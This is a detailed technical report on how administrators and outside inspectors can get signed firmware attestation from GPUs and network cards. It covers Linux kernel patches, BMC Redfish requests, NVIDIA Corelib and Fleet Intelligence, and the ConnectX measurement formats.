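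Much of the delay comes from a dispute over whether the kernel or the ordinary programs that run on top of it (user space) should decide if a device is trustworthy.

Wunner wanted the kernel to be able to authenticate devices without user space. An administrator would set a rule, such as refusing a driver to any device that fails authentication, and the kernel would apply it using its list of trusted root certificates. In the discussion under Cameron's 2024 patch, Dan Williams, who led the work on PCI TSM, objected that in every use he knew of, user space audited devices after the fact. Wunner gave the counterexample of a Chromebook that checks devices plugged into its Thunderbolt port, but was also willing to let user space decide if an administrator preferred that. Williams replied that CMA shouldn't guarantee that every capable device would authenticate before its driver loads, because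 TSM couldn't guarantee that.

Williams (2026) acknowledged that when a computer wakes from sleep, its devices may start working before any ordinary program runs. This is the best argument for a kernel check. If the verifier program is on a disk that itself needs checking, the kernel has to handle that disk without it.

In response, Jason Gunthorpe proposed splitting the work between user space and the kernel. User space verifies a device once, with help from a remote service if necessary, and the kernel records the public key that the device used. When the computer wakes up, the kernel sends the device a fresh nonce and checks that the same key signed the reply. Gunthorpe called this a "same-device check" and argued that it needs neither a keyring nor a policy.

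Wunner objected that a device can fake any information it presents, so the only safe test is a signature that leads back to a trusted root. But the same-device check also requires a new signature, and a replacement card can't produce one without the original card's private key.

The root certificate check has the larger weakness. Suppose a remote service approves a card, and an attacker swaps it for another genuine card from the same maker while the computer sleeps. The new card's certificate chain leads to the same root, so the kernel accepts it, even if the remote service would have rejected its firmware. Gunthorpe argued that this would "completely destroy the entire security model". The kernel should still compare the new measurements with the earlier ones where it can, because some devices keep the same key when their firmware changes.

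Judging measurements in the kernel for the first time would be much harder. Cameron pointed out that their contents vary widely between devices and that the specifications define only a small part of them. A kernel interface for every maker's format would be difficult to design and probably impossible to keep current.

By March 2026, the developers had mostly agreed that the kernel would check that the signature matches the certificates the device presented, and that user space would decide whether to trust those certificates and the measurements. Gunthorpe added that the interface must also work with an external verifier, which probably means accepting a nonce from user space. In a message that Gunthorpe quotes, Williams described the new meaning of `authenticated` as "evidence ready".

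That makes the word misleading for anyone who reads only the file. The May series leaves the choice of trusted roots to user space, so a counterfeit card with the counterfeiter's own root certificate could also show up as authenticated.

Williams said in February that an option for automatic authentication would be fine, as long as it wasn't the only behaviour. Later in the same discussion, Williams proposed making CMA a TSM driver. Wunner asked that this not prevent other parts of the kernel from using SPDM, since disks on older interfaces such as SCSI and ATA need it too.

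For an outside inspector, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because the operator controls both the kernel and user space. The inspector needs to supply the nonce and receive the complete signed record. The 2024 series came close to allowing both, but the May 2026 series allows neither.

### What Linux has merged

Some of the groundwork is in the mainline Linux kernel. In March 2025, the kernel gained an option to use DOE mailboxes without CXL, a related standard for attaching memory. Linus Torvalds merged the PCI TSM framework for Linux 6.19 on 6 December 2025, according to the kernel's merge-tracking bot.

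That merge set up link encryption through platform firmware, by Williams's description, and included code for one processor maker, AMD. It didn't give the host a way to attest a device, as Williams said in a February 2026 message that Wunner quotes.

CMA was still a set of proposed patches in late June 2026. As of the test release 7.2-rc5, the framework's main source file had not changed since November 2025. This fits with CMA still being outside the kernel, but it is weak evidence because the May patches didn't touch that file. On any later kernel, an administrator can look for the build option `CONFIG_PCI_CMA`, the name used in every version of the patches since 2024. If the option is missing, a program with root access can still operate the mailbox registers itself, but it may collide with a kernel driver using the same mailbox.

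### The BMC and its management bus

The BMC has its own processor, memory and usually its own network port, and it runs whenever the server has standby power. It communicates with cards using MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol), another DMTF standard. MCTP can run over SMBus, a slow two-wire bus found in most servers; over I3C, the faster successor to SMBus; or inside messages on the PCIe link.

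The BMC gives each device a one-byte address. It then splits every message into packets, normally with 64 bytes of content each. The first byte of the message identifies the protocol (5 for SPDM). A 37-byte measurement request fits into one packet. The response with 64 measurement blocks, which took 917 reads through the PCIe mailbox, takes 58 packets. An SMBus running at 100 kHz is slow, but it transfers these packets in a little under 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a daily check. The card needs additional time to sign the response.

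MCTP doesn't authenticate endpoints. The BMC can still tell from the wiring which slot a response came from, at least on a simple SMBus layout. A remote verifier has to trust the BMC about the slot, because the card's signature doesn't cover it.

The operating system isn't involved in the exchange, so an attacker who controls only the host can't redirect the request. But on many servers, root on the host can create BMC accounts or reset their passwords through a local interface, and can sometimes install BMC firmware. An administrator who wants to rely on the BMC during a break-in should turn those functions off beforehand.

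### A Redfish request, step by step

Administrators normally query the BMC through Redfish, DMTF's web interface for server management, rather than sending MCTP packets themselves. Redfish has a resource called `ComponentIntegrity` for this purpose.

An administrator first gets the list of devices from `/redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity`. Each entry gives the type of evidence (SPDM or TPM), the protocol version, the component it belongs to and the address for requesting measurements. Suppose the list has an entry `NIC1` for a network card that uses SPDM 1.1. The administrator generates a random nonce and sends:

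```
POST /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity/NIC1/Actions/
     ComponentIntegrity.SPDMGetSignedMeasurements

{
  "Nonce": "3b1f7c90a2d84e65f01b9c7733ae5d12480fb6c9e17a2d5c94036be8df21a750",
  "SlotId": 0,
  "MeasurementIndices": [1, 2]
}
```

`SlotId` selects the certificate chain, and `MeasurementIndices` selects the measurement blocks, where 255 means all of them. DMTF's definition makes both fields and the nonce optional. If the nonce is missing, the BMC chooses one, and the administrator cannot tell whether the answer is fresh. A remote verifier should therefore always send its own nonce.

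The BMC converts this into SPDM messages. It could ask for block 1 without a signature, then for block 2 with the nonce and a signature that covers both exchanges. Some BMCs take a while and first return the address of a task, which the administrator checks until the result is ready. The reply looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "Version": "1.1",
  "HashingAlgorithm": "TPM_ALG_SHA_384",
  "SigningAlgorithm": "TPM_ALG_ECDSA_ECC_NIST_P384",
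  "Certificate": { "@odata.id": "/redfish/v1/Chassis/NIC1/Certificates/1" },
  "SignedMeasurements": "EeAAARFg..."
}
```

`SignedMeasurements` holds the SPDM requests and responses in base64. The first eight characters decode to `11 E0 00 01 11 60`. The first four bytes are the complete request for block 1: version 1.1, `GET_MEASUREMENTS`, no signature, index 1. The next two bytes, `11 60`, begin the card's response. For SPDM 1.2 and later, the field also includes the negotiation messages.

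The administrator then downloads the certificate chain from the address in the reply and checks the signature on another computer. As with NVIDIA's sample, the nonce to compare is the one inside the signed data. HTTPS protects the connection to the BMC but doesn't authenticate the card.

### Which servers support it

HPE supports SPDM in iLO 6, the BMC of its ProLiant Gen11 servers. iLO can authenticate PCIe cards and lists the results under `ComponentIntegrity`. Dell's iDRAC controllers use SPDM to authenticate some storage controllers and network cards. NVIDIA's HGX boards, which carry up to eight GPUs, have their own management controller, which provides signed GPU measurements through Redfish.

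OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system used by several cloud companies and server makers, has a published design for providing SPDM evidence through Redfish. A server that runs OpenBMC may lack this feature, because each maker builds its own version. NVIDIA's version includes an SPDM service.

A BMC that supports SPDM also needs cards that answer over MCTP, and many cards don't. Buyers should therefore ask about the exact combination of server, card and firmware, or request the `ComponentIntegrity` list from a test machine. Some BMCs report only a result, such as "authenticated", which is enough for an alert but gives an outside verifier no evidence to check.

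### The maker's own library

A card maker can avoid the standard transports. A program calls the maker's library, the library calls the driver, and the driver exchanges messages with the card over whatever channel the two already share. NVIDIA's Corelib collects GPU evidence this way. The evidence can still be ordinary SPDM, as NVIDIA's Blackwell sample is, so an outside verifier can check it without the library.

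The device maker can support this route with a software update, without waiting for kernel developers or server makers. But the administrator has to trust the library and driver to reach the right card, and also has to trust the operating system beneath them. Many libraries can also check the evidence and report a verdict. If the host may be compromised, the evidence needs to be checked on another computer, because an attacker with root access can change the library's verdict.

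### Comparing the routes

| | Operating system through DOE | BMC over MCTP | Maker's library and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a working operating system | Yes | No, but the card needs power | Yes |
| Needs root access | Yes | No, but it needs a BMC account | Depends on the maker |
| Survives a compromised host | No | Yes, if the host can't take over the BMC | No |
| Supported today | Only as Linux patches, as of mid-2026 | On some servers, with some cards | For some makers' own devices |

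The server's start-up firmware, which the table leaves out, can also send SPDM requests to devices through DOE before the operating system loads. The firmware can record the results in the server's TPM.

An administrator who doubts the host but trusts the BMC should use the BMC route where the hardware allows it. None of the routes is enough for an inspector who distrusts the server's owner, because the owner controls both the host and the BMC.

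Using two routes can catch some problems that a single route would miss. If an administrator queries a card through both the BMC and the host, each time with a new nonce, the public keys should normally match. A mismatch could mean that one request reached a different device, but it could also be harmless. On boards with an external root of trust, a separate chip with its own key may answer the BMC.

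## Which GPUs can attest with confidential computing off?

With CC off, NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can sign a report of their own firmware. NVIDIA doesn't document a way to get one from its earlier GPUs. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib, the library that collected the sample evidence decoded earlier, lists only Blackwell. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, a guide to setting up a monitoring agent, lists "Blackwell and newer GPUs".

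Some older boards have a partial substitute, an external root-of-trust chip that protects the GPU's flash memory. NVIDIA (2022) describes one for the A100, and NVIDIA (2024) describes one for the H100 NVL. The chip can attest the firmware in flash, but a GPU also runs firmware that is never stored there.

The list was shorter until recently. In the 2024 NVIDIA developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a user asked which other GPUs supported SPDM and attestation. According to the reply, the answer for the time being was "effectively just Hopper", because Ampere Protected Memory, a forerunner of CC mode, had SPDM more as a proof of concept.

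| Generation | What signs the report | CC mode | How to request it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ampere (V100, T4) | Nothing | – | – | NVIDIA dates measured boot to Hopper |
| Ampere (A100) | The GPU, as a proof of concept | Ampere Protected Memory | No route in general use | 2024 forum answer |
| Ampere boards with an external chip | The external chip | No condition given | Probably the BMC | NVIDIA's A100 brief |
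| Hopper (H100) | The GPU | On | NVIDIA's management library, in a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA's SDK documentation |
| Hopper boards with an external chip | The external chip | Probably on or off | The BMC, if it supports this | NVIDIA's H100 NVL brief |
| Blackwell (B200) | The GPU | On | Same as Hopper | NVIDIA's CC release notes |
| Blackwell (B200) | The GPU | Off | Corelib | NVIDIA's Corelib documentation |
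| Vera Rubin | The GPU | Off | NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service | NVIDIA's announcement of the service |

### A second chip on some Ampere boards

The forum answer is about reports from the GPU itself. A table in NVIDIA's A100 brief also separates the GPU's own security features from those that need another chip. The GPU's internal root of trust provides secure boot, secure firmware updates and protection against rollback to older firmware, but not firmware attestation. For attestation, the board needs a CEC1712, a separate security chip that checks the contents of the flash memory before letting the GPU boot.

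Some boards lack the CEC chip because NVIDIA ran short and began selling versions of six Ampere products without it, from the small A2 to the A100 80GB. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* warned customers that these versions lose firmware attestation, key revocation and firmware updates through the management bus. NVIDIA expected the protection inside the GPU to be enough for most customers. The notice is undated but is probably from around March 2022, when NVIDIA revised the A100 brief to describe both versions.

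A100 cards with and without the chip can look identical, but the part number on the back differs. On an A100 80GB with the chip, it has the form 900-21001-XXXX-0XX. Without the chip, the last group starts with 1 instead of 0. `nvidia-smi -q` also shows which version a card is. Neither the part number nor the `nvidia-smi` output is signed, so an owner who needs to be sure should try to get a signed response from the chip.

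Requesting the report may take some work, because the brief names neither the protocol nor the software for doing so. It reserves two addresses for the chip on I2C, the two-wire bus on which SMBus is based, which suggests that NVIDIA expected a management controller to request the report. An owner should ask the server maker whether the server's BMC can do this before relying on it.

### Hopper with CC off

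The H100 has the hardware to sign a report. In CC mode, a program in the confidential virtual machine calls NVML, the management library that comes with NVIDIA's driver. NVML calls the driver, which requests signed measurements from the GSP, according to a user who traced the steps in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The GSP handles SPDM messages in one partition and signs them in another, according to another thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*.

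With CC off, NVIDIA's host tools don't support attestation on Hopper. Corelib doesn't list Hopper, and the monitoring agent runs on it "without attestation". The obstacle is probably software, because the chip already has the key and the signing code. NVIDIA could in principle extend Corelib to Hopper, but an owner couldn't, because the firmware that would have to respond to attestation requests runs only if NVIDIA has signed it.

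An operator could switch a Hopper GPU into CC mode to attest it and then switch it back. This requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, and the GPU has to restart for each switch. The attestation report would confirm that the GPU is genuine and describe the firmware it loaded when it started in CC mode. It wouldn't cover the firmware the GPU loads when it restarts with CC off. The report might still be enough for an inventory of genuine chips.

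### Can the BMC attest a Hopper GPU?

The external root of trust is a better option on Hopper boards that have one. It starts before the GPU and controls the flash memory. According to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, it also acts as an SPDM responder and provides "out-of-band attestation of itself and the FLASH contents". Out-of-band means without going through the host's operating system. NVIDIA's H100 NVL brief lists remote attestation among the chip's functions.

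Neither source makes this conditional on CC mode, and there is no obvious reason it would be. CC is an operating mode of the GPU, and the external chip runs its part of the process before the GPU boots.

The BMC still has to pass on the request. The management controller on HGX boards can do this through Redfish, and NVIDIA's DGX servers contain the same kind of board. So an administrator can very probably attest a Hopper GPU in an HGX or DGX server with CC off, but the signature is likely to come from the external chip.

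NVIDIA's public documents describe this route more clearly for hardware other than GPUs. NVIDIA says that on its NVLink switch trays, which connect GPUs across a rack, the BMC collects measurements over SPDM 1.1 and offers them under `ComponentIntegrity`. The reference values it describes there are for external roots of trust that guard the BMC, an FPGA, the main processor's start-up firmware and the NVLink switch chips, but none that guard GPUs. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also lists external roots of trust among the devices that support SPDM over MCTP, but doesn't mention GPUs. An administrator might therefore get a valid signature from a GPU's external chip and have no published value to compare the measurement with.

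Supermicro's management software has a command, *GetGpuERoTInfo*, that reads the firmware version of each GPU's external root of trust on servers with NVIDIA's MGX design. It works from the host or through the BMC's network port, so management software can evidently reach the chip. The command prints only a version string, not signed evidence.

The quickest way to check a particular server is to request its `ComponentIntegrity` list with CC off. If the list has an entry for a GPU or its external root of trust, the administrator can request signed measurements and see from the certificate which chip signed them.

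A report from the external chip covers the chip itself and the contents of the flash, but not the GSP's main firmware, which the driver loads from the server's disk. If an attacker replaces that firmware file with an older, vulnerable release that NVIDIA hasn't revoked, the GPU accepts it and the report doesn't change.

### What does NVML cover outside CC mode?

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about using NVML to collect evidence when CC is off. The front page for its Attestation SDK, a set of tools for collecting and checking evidence, lists both NVML and Corelib for this. The *Introduction* to `nvattest`, the SDK's command-line tool, lists NVML for CC mode and Corelib for use outside it.

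The `nvattest` version is almost certainly correct. The NVML functions that return a GPU's attestation report and certificate have `ConfCompute` in their names. NVIDIA's monitoring agent is further evidence, since it attests only systems with CC off, uses Corelib as its source and leaves out Hopper. If NVML could return a signed report from a Hopper GPU with CC off, NVIDIA would have had little reason to exclude it.

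With CC off, NVML still provides the version numbers that `nvidia-smi` prints, but they are unsigned. An administrator can check whether attestation works with CC off by running `nvattest collect-evidence --device gpu`, which uses NVML by default. I expect it to return an error.

### Collecting evidence with Corelib

The change came early in 2026. According to NVIDIA's documentation, version 1.0.0 of the Attestation SDK, released in January, required a GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA released version 1.1.0, the minimum for Corelib, in February and version 1.2.0 in March. It was still updating the documentation in June (*Attestation SDK CLI*, 2026).

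Corelib runs on Linux, on both x86 and 64-bit Arm processors. After installing it and checking the SDK's version with `nvattest version`, an administrator can collect evidence like this:

```
NONCE=$(openssl rand -hex 32)

sudo nvattest collect-evidence \
  --gpu-evidence-source=corelib \
  --gpu-architecture=blackwell \
  --nonce=$NONCE \
  --format=json
```

The first line generates a nonce. A remote verifier would supply its own instead. The command also works without a nonce, but NVIDIA recommends always supplying one in production. The guide's example contains a fixed nonce, and anyone who copies it into a script loses the protection against replay.

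Corelib needs root access to reach the GPU, so the command uses `sudo`. Without it, the command stops with "Permission denied", so a tenant who has only an ordinary account on a shared server can't collect the evidence and has to ask the operator for it.

The administrator must set the evidence source to `corelib`, because the default is NVML. They must also specify the GPU's architecture, or the command fails. The `arch` field in the output may repeat what the administrator typed, which is another reason for a verifier to ignore it.

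The output is a JSON file with a list called `evidences`, which in NVIDIA's sample has one entry with the fields decoded earlier. After the list come `result_code` and `result_message`, which are 0 and "Ok" in the sample. These values mean only that the tool collected the evidence. `collect-evidence` doesn't check the evidence, so a GPU with the wrong firmware could produce the same values.

A separate command, `nvattest attest`, checks the evidence, either locally or by sending it to a remote service. The command also accepts evidence from a file, which makes it possible to collect evidence on the GPU server and verify it on a computer that the server's operator doesn't control.

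NVIDIA says Corelib establishes "secure SPDM sessions" with the GPU's firmware. These sessions protect only the messages between the library and the GPU, so the GPU remains outside CC mode.

Corelib may not need the GPU driver, unlike most makers' libraries, which go through it. NVIDIA's software requirements are root access and the SDK. If Corelib finds no GPU, the guide suggests looking for the card with `lspci`, a Linux command that lists PCIe devices whether or not they have a driver.

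In CC mode, the GPU's signed measurements cover the firmware in flash, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, according to the answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. If Corelib collects a report before the driver has loaded, the report can't cover the firmware that the driver loads. An administrator could compare a report collected before loading the driver with one collected afterwards. If none of the measurements changes, the report probably doesn't cover that firmware even when it is running.

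NVIDIA uses the name "Blackwell" for data-centre GPUs such as the B200 and also for gaming and workstation cards, and the Corelib documentation doesn't break the generation down by model. Anyone planning to attest a gaming or workstation card should first test that it works.

### Daily checks with Fleet Intelligence

Running a command by hand is impractical for thousands of GPUs, but NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence can collect attestation evidence automatically from newer ones. The free monitoring service is for owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. An agent on each server sends temperature, power, error and utilisation data to NVIDIA's cloud, along with any attestation evidence.

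According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, to join, an administrator exchanges an access key for a token, and the agent stores the token with three addresses at NVIDIA's service, for metrics, logs and nonces. The nonce therefore presumably comes from NVIDIA, as it should when the verifier is remote. The agent collects signed measurements through the Attestation SDK and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The customer sees the result on a dashboard and can download it in a report. The checks run daily or on demand.

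The agent can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but only monitor Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA's installation guide also limits the agent's attestation to systems with confidential computing off, whereas attestation usually requires it to be on.

The service can't attest every GPU that its precheck accepts. A Hopper server, for example, can pass every test and never produce a signed report. The agent runs `fleetint precheck` before enrolment, and it accepts Ampere, Ada Lovelace (the generation of the L40S, from about the same time as Hopper), Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The precheck also looks for `nvattest`, even on a server whose GPUs can't use it for attestation in this service.

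NVIDIA's documents also conflict on Rubin. The agent installs Corelib as its source of GPU evidence, but Corelib's documentation covers GPUs only up to Blackwell. NVIDIA probably added Rubin and didn't update the page. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that its verifiers return, is probably out of date too. The architecture check described there still requires a report from an Ampere or Hopper GPU, although NVIDIA has supported attestation of the B200 in CC mode since 2025. When two of these pages conflict, a test on the hardware is more reliable than either page.

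The announcement isn't clear about how much firmware the daily check covers. It describes the reference values as coming from builds of the vBIOS, the firmware in the GPU's flash, and doesn't mention the separate values for firmware that the driver loads. This could be a simplification for a general audience, or the daily check could cover less firmware than the one in CC mode.

For a large operator, Fleet Intelligence is probably the easiest way to find a GPU with outdated or altered firmware. The agent doesn't change the host's configuration, and NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code. But the operator must be willing to send daily operating data to its supplier. Fleet Intelligence is less useful to an outside inspector, because the dashboard in the operator's account shows NVIDIA's verdict but not the evidence. The inspector could instead ask the operator to run `nvattest` with a new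 nonce, since the agent's installation already includes the tool and Corelib.

### Why an update can't fix an older GPU

Suppose NVIDIA released new firmware for the V100, a GPU from 2017, that hashed the GPU's code and signed the result. The firmware would need a private key. If every copy of the update contained the same key, anyone who extracted it could impersonate any V100.

Each GPU could instead generate its own key pair, but NVIDIA would then have to certify the public key. The certificate request would come over the internet from a host that NVIDIA doesn't control, and a program impersonating a V100 could send the same request. NVIDIA avoids this problem by recording the key at the factory, where it has the physical chip.

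The key would also have to be stored safely. An update can't give the chip a secret like the one DICE relies on, or a circuit that stops later firmware from reading that secret.

Measurement also needs hardware support, because otherwise the code that takes the measurement is part of the firmware being checked. On the H100, read-only boot code in the FSP starts the measurement, and the results go into registers that hold running hashes. Firmware can add to these registers but can't overwrite them.

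Secure boot helps this idea a little. If a GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, the measuring code in an update would at least start out genuine. But a vulnerability in any release that NVIDIA hasn't revoked could let an attacker read the key and from then on sign whatever the verifier expects.

Ampere is harder to classify. Ampere Protected Memory used SPDM, so the A100 may well have some of the necessary hardware, and *GPU Claims* still allows for Ampere reports. But NVIDIA's A100 brief lists "No" for firmware attestation by the GPU chip. Even if the hardware is capable of it, an owner can't turn that proof of concept into a supported feature.

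An older GPU still offers some protection. NVIDIA has required signatures on some of its GPUs' firmware since 2014, so an attacker can't just write arbitrary code to the flash. On the A100, an administrator can also stop the host from updating the firmware. If the board has no external chip, the administrator has to reapply this setting after every GPU reset.

The administrator gets no proof to show someone else, because the version numbers in `nvidia-smi` are unsigned. An inspector with physical access could read the flash chip directly and compare its contents with a known copy. On the A100, the chip holds only 8 megabits (1 MiB). The inspector would have to allow for data that differs from board to board. Reading flash chips one by one is slow, and it doesn't cover the firmware that the driver loads.

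### AMD and Intel

AMD's Instinct GPUs, the main alternative to NVIDIA's for training large models, have a Platform Security Processor. According to the Linux kernel's documentation for AMD's driver, this processor validates and loads firmware for other parts of the GPU, which is secure boot. AMD's command-line tool, `amd-smi`, can list the firmware versions, but the list is unsigned, like NVIDIA's.

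Neither feature gives an outside party a signed report. AMD is one of the companies behind Caliptra, an open design for an internal root of trust with DICE and measurements, and a GPU that contained it would have the hardware needed for such a report. A buyer would need to confirm support in a particular Instinct model with AMD, preferably by asking for a sample of the evidence and the root certificate needed to check it. If a server's BMC lists the GPUs under `ComponentIntegrity`, the administrator can also request measurements from them without AMD software.

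Intel sells data-centre GPUs under the names Max and Flex. It also runs a remote attestation service, Trust Authority, but the GPU attestation that Intel (2026) describes is for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 in CC mode. The service can combine the result with evidence from a confidential virtual machine. The attestation described doesn't cover Max or Flex GPUs, or NVIDIA GPUs with CC off. Buyers of Max and Flex GPUs should ask Intel the same questions that buyers of AMD GPUs should ask AMD.

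Intel's Gaudi accelerators, which do the same work as GPUs but have a different design, come closer. Their Linux driver lets a program request an attestation report of the boot. The program supplies a nonce and gets back register values, a signature and a certificate. The format resembles a TPM's and isn't SPDM, so a verifier would need separate software. The nonce is only 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. If a card took a tenth of a second to sign each answer, an attacker would need more than 13 years to record the answers to every nonce. The driver's interface doesn't tie the request to a CC mode, but whether a card answers also depends on its firmware, so a buyer should test the exact model.

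## What do network cards report about themselves?

NVIDIA's recent network cards can sign a report of their own firmware whether or not the GPUs beside them have confidential computing on. NVIDIA publishes a description of almost every value in the report, so a buyer can see in advance what it covers.

### Why a network card matters in a training run

Training a large model spreads the work over many servers. In the simplest arrangement, each server holds a full copy of the model, and after every step the servers average their gradients, the corrections they computed for the model's parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient produces 14 GB of gradients. With the usual ring method of averaging, each server sends nearly twice that, or almost 28 GB, per step.

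With confidential computing off, the network card can use GPUDirect RDMA. This configuration suits large clusters best, but it also gives the card's firmware direct access to GPU memory. An IOMMU doesn't protect the gradients, because the host has to give the card access to the memory that holds them. Malicious firmware could copy the gradients or change them before another server uses them.

### The NVIDIA devices that attest

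NVIDIA lists five network products that attest with SPDM 1.1: the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards, the BlueField-3 DPU (a network card with its own general-purpose processors), and the NVLink 6 switch chip. It does not list confidential computing as a condition for any of them. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, all five answer over MCTP, so the request normally comes from a BMC.

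Some ConnectX-7 cards need a firmware update before they can report measurements. According to NVIDIA's release notes for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.33.4030, a card running that version could send its certificates but answered `CHALLENGE` and `GET_MEASUREMENTS` with a "not ready" response. The 28.38 series added measurements. According to the notes, SPDM also works only on secure cards with production certificates, which may exclude engineering samples.

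NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists SHA-384 as the only hash algorithm for these devices, but the firmware measurements are 64-byte SHA-512 hashes. SHA-384 is probably the algorithm for the protocol's own records. A verifier that parses every measurement as a 48-byte SHA-384 hash will misread the report.

### Certificates that contain firmware hashes

A ConnectX-7 sends seven certificates from slot 0, which NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* numbers L1 to L7:

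| Certificate | Where it comes from | Firmware evidence inside |
|---|---|---|
| L1–L3 | The card's firmware image | None |
| L4 | The factory, in write-protected memory | None |
| L5 | The card creates it at boot | Hash of the hardware configuration and first changeable code |
| L6 | The card creates it at boot | Hash of the runtime firmware |
| L7 | The card creates it at boot | Hash of the runtime firmware |

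The key for L7 signs the measurements. NVIDIA describes the hashes in L6 and L7 identically, though they may cover different parts of the firmware. The chain ends at L6 on BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates*.

Because the chain follows DICE, a firmware update should change the keys that the card creates at boot. An administrator who identifies cards by the signing key would then mistake a card for a new one after every update. The key in the L4 certificate is a better choice for an inventory, since NVIDIA installs that certificate during production.

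The hashes in the certificates also let a requester check the firmware if it supports `CHALLENGE` but not `GET_MEASUREMENTS`. If the card proves that it holds the last key in the chain, the certificates above that key show which firmware the card loaded. The requester still needs reference hashes to compare against, and NVIDIA supplies those for ConnectX-7 only on request.

ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 follow an early draft of the certificate format and put the hashes under an identifier that the Trusted Computing Group, which defines DICE, reserves for a different structure. A standard parser may therefore reject or misread the hashes. ConnectX-9 uses another identifier, so a verifier for a mixed cluster has to handle both identifiers.

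All of these cards let the customer install certificate chains in other slots. A company could use its own chain to mark the cards it owns, which NVIDIA's chain can't do.

### ConnectX-7, one measurement at a time

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* defines three versions of the report. Each adds to the one before:

| Content | Available from | Reference value from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| M-0: fuses and straps | Firmware 28.38 | No |
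| M-1: first changeable code | Firmware 28.38 | Yes |
| M-2: secondary boot code | Firmware 28.38 | Yes |
| M-3: runtime code | Firmware 28.38 | Yes |
| M-4: manifest of hashes | Firmware 28.38 | Yes |
| Version of the report format | Releases after April 2025 | Yes |
| Device identifier | Releases after April 2025 | Yes |
| Debug-token status | A future release | Yes, all zeros |

M-0 is a hash of the chip's security settings. Some come from straps on the board and others from fuses, which the maker burns permanently into the chip. These settings can control, for example, whether the chip enforces secure boot. NVIDIA publishes no reference value for M-0, so a verifier can't check whether a new card has the right settings. It can still record the hash when the card arrives and flag any later change.

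NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains that the reference files include only measurements that affect the device's security. Yet they leave out M-0, which NVIDIA labels "IC Security Parameters". A likelier reason for leaving it out is that its settings differ between cards, so no single value would fit them all.

M-1 covers the first code that an update can change, and M-2 covers the code that continues the boot. Both pieces of code run before the main firmware and could tamper with it, so a verifier shouldn't accept a good M-3 if M-1 or M-2 is bad.

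M-3 covers the runtime code, the firmware that manages the card while it carries traffic. M-3 should change if someone installs a different release. It doesn't cover the traffic itself or the rules and connections that the host sets up after boot.

M-4 is harder to interpret because NVIDIA calls it a "hashes manifest" in the measurement list and "boot level 4 firmware" in *Reference Integrity Manifest*. It is probably a hash of a list of hashes for sections of the firmware image. If so, it could reveal a change in a section that M-1 to M-3 don't cover.

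The device identifier contains the PCI codes for the maker and model of both the card and the complete board, plus one byte that NVIDIA defines. It has no serial number, so two cards of the same model can report the same identifier.

A verifier should read the format version before anything else, because the numbering isn't stable. In version 1.1.0 of the report, index 7 holds the device identifier. In version 1.2.0, it holds the debug-token status, and the identifier moves to index 8. The version itself is at index 6 in both. For version 1.2.0, the complete block is

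```
06 01 07 00 83 04 00 00 02 00 01
```

The first seven bytes of the version block give the index (6), DMTF's format (1), the length of the rest (7), the type (0x83, raw firmware configuration) and the length of the value (4). The last four bytes hold the patch number (0, in one byte), the minor version (2, in two bytes) and the major version (1, in one byte). The original report had no version block.

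The type codes do not reliably indicate what the blocks contain. M-0 has the code for changeable firmware but describes hardware settings, so a general-purpose verifier that interprets blocks by type alone would mistake it for firmware.

### What ConnectX-9 adds

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* describes a much more detailed report. In its newest version, 1.3.0, the contents are:

| Index | Content | Form | Reference value from NVIDIA |
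|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the report format | Raw | Yes |
| 2 | Security controller firmware | Hash | Yes |
| 3–6 | Firmware configuration | Hashes | Yes |
| 7–8 | Firmware version numbers | Raw | Yes |
| 9–10 | Security version numbers | Raw | Yes |
| 11 | Main NIC firmware | Hash | Yes |
| 12 | Hardware configuration | Hash | No |
| 13 | "Instance-based" hardware configuration | Hash | No |
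| 14 | Debug-token status | Raw | Yes, all zeros |
| 15–16 | Firmware hashes from the certificates | Raw | Yes |
| 17 | Device identifier | Raw | Yes |
| 18 | Minimum security version numbers | Raw | No |
| 19–49 | Filler | Raw | No |
| 50 | Debug-token configuration | Raw | No |
| 51 | Device identifiers in a second format | Raw | Yes |

The security controller is an embedded processor that handles the card's security functions. Its firmware and the main NIC firmware have separate hashes, so a failed check shows which of the two changed.

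The four configuration hashes address a gap in the ConnectX-7 report, because the same firmware can behave differently under different settings. Two hashes cover NVIDIA's configuration and two cover that of the OEM, the company that sells the card or server under its own name. In each pair, one hash is for the platform and one is for the NIC. NVIDIA doesn't list the settings the hashes cover. Those settings probably don't include anything an administrator changes later, because otherwise every customised card would fail to match the published values.

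The minimum security version, at index 18, indicates whether the card could be rolled back to older firmware, which the current version alone can't show. Suppose the NIC firmware has security version 5 and the minimum is 3. The card has the latest fixes, but it would presumably still accept a release from two security versions ago, which an attacker could install to exploit its flaws. NVIDIA leaves the minimum out of its reference file, so the verifier has to compare the current and minimum versions itself.

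The two firmware hashes at indices 15 and 16 should match those in the card's certificates. A mismatch would mean either that there is a fault or that someone has combined a report with the wrong certificate chain.

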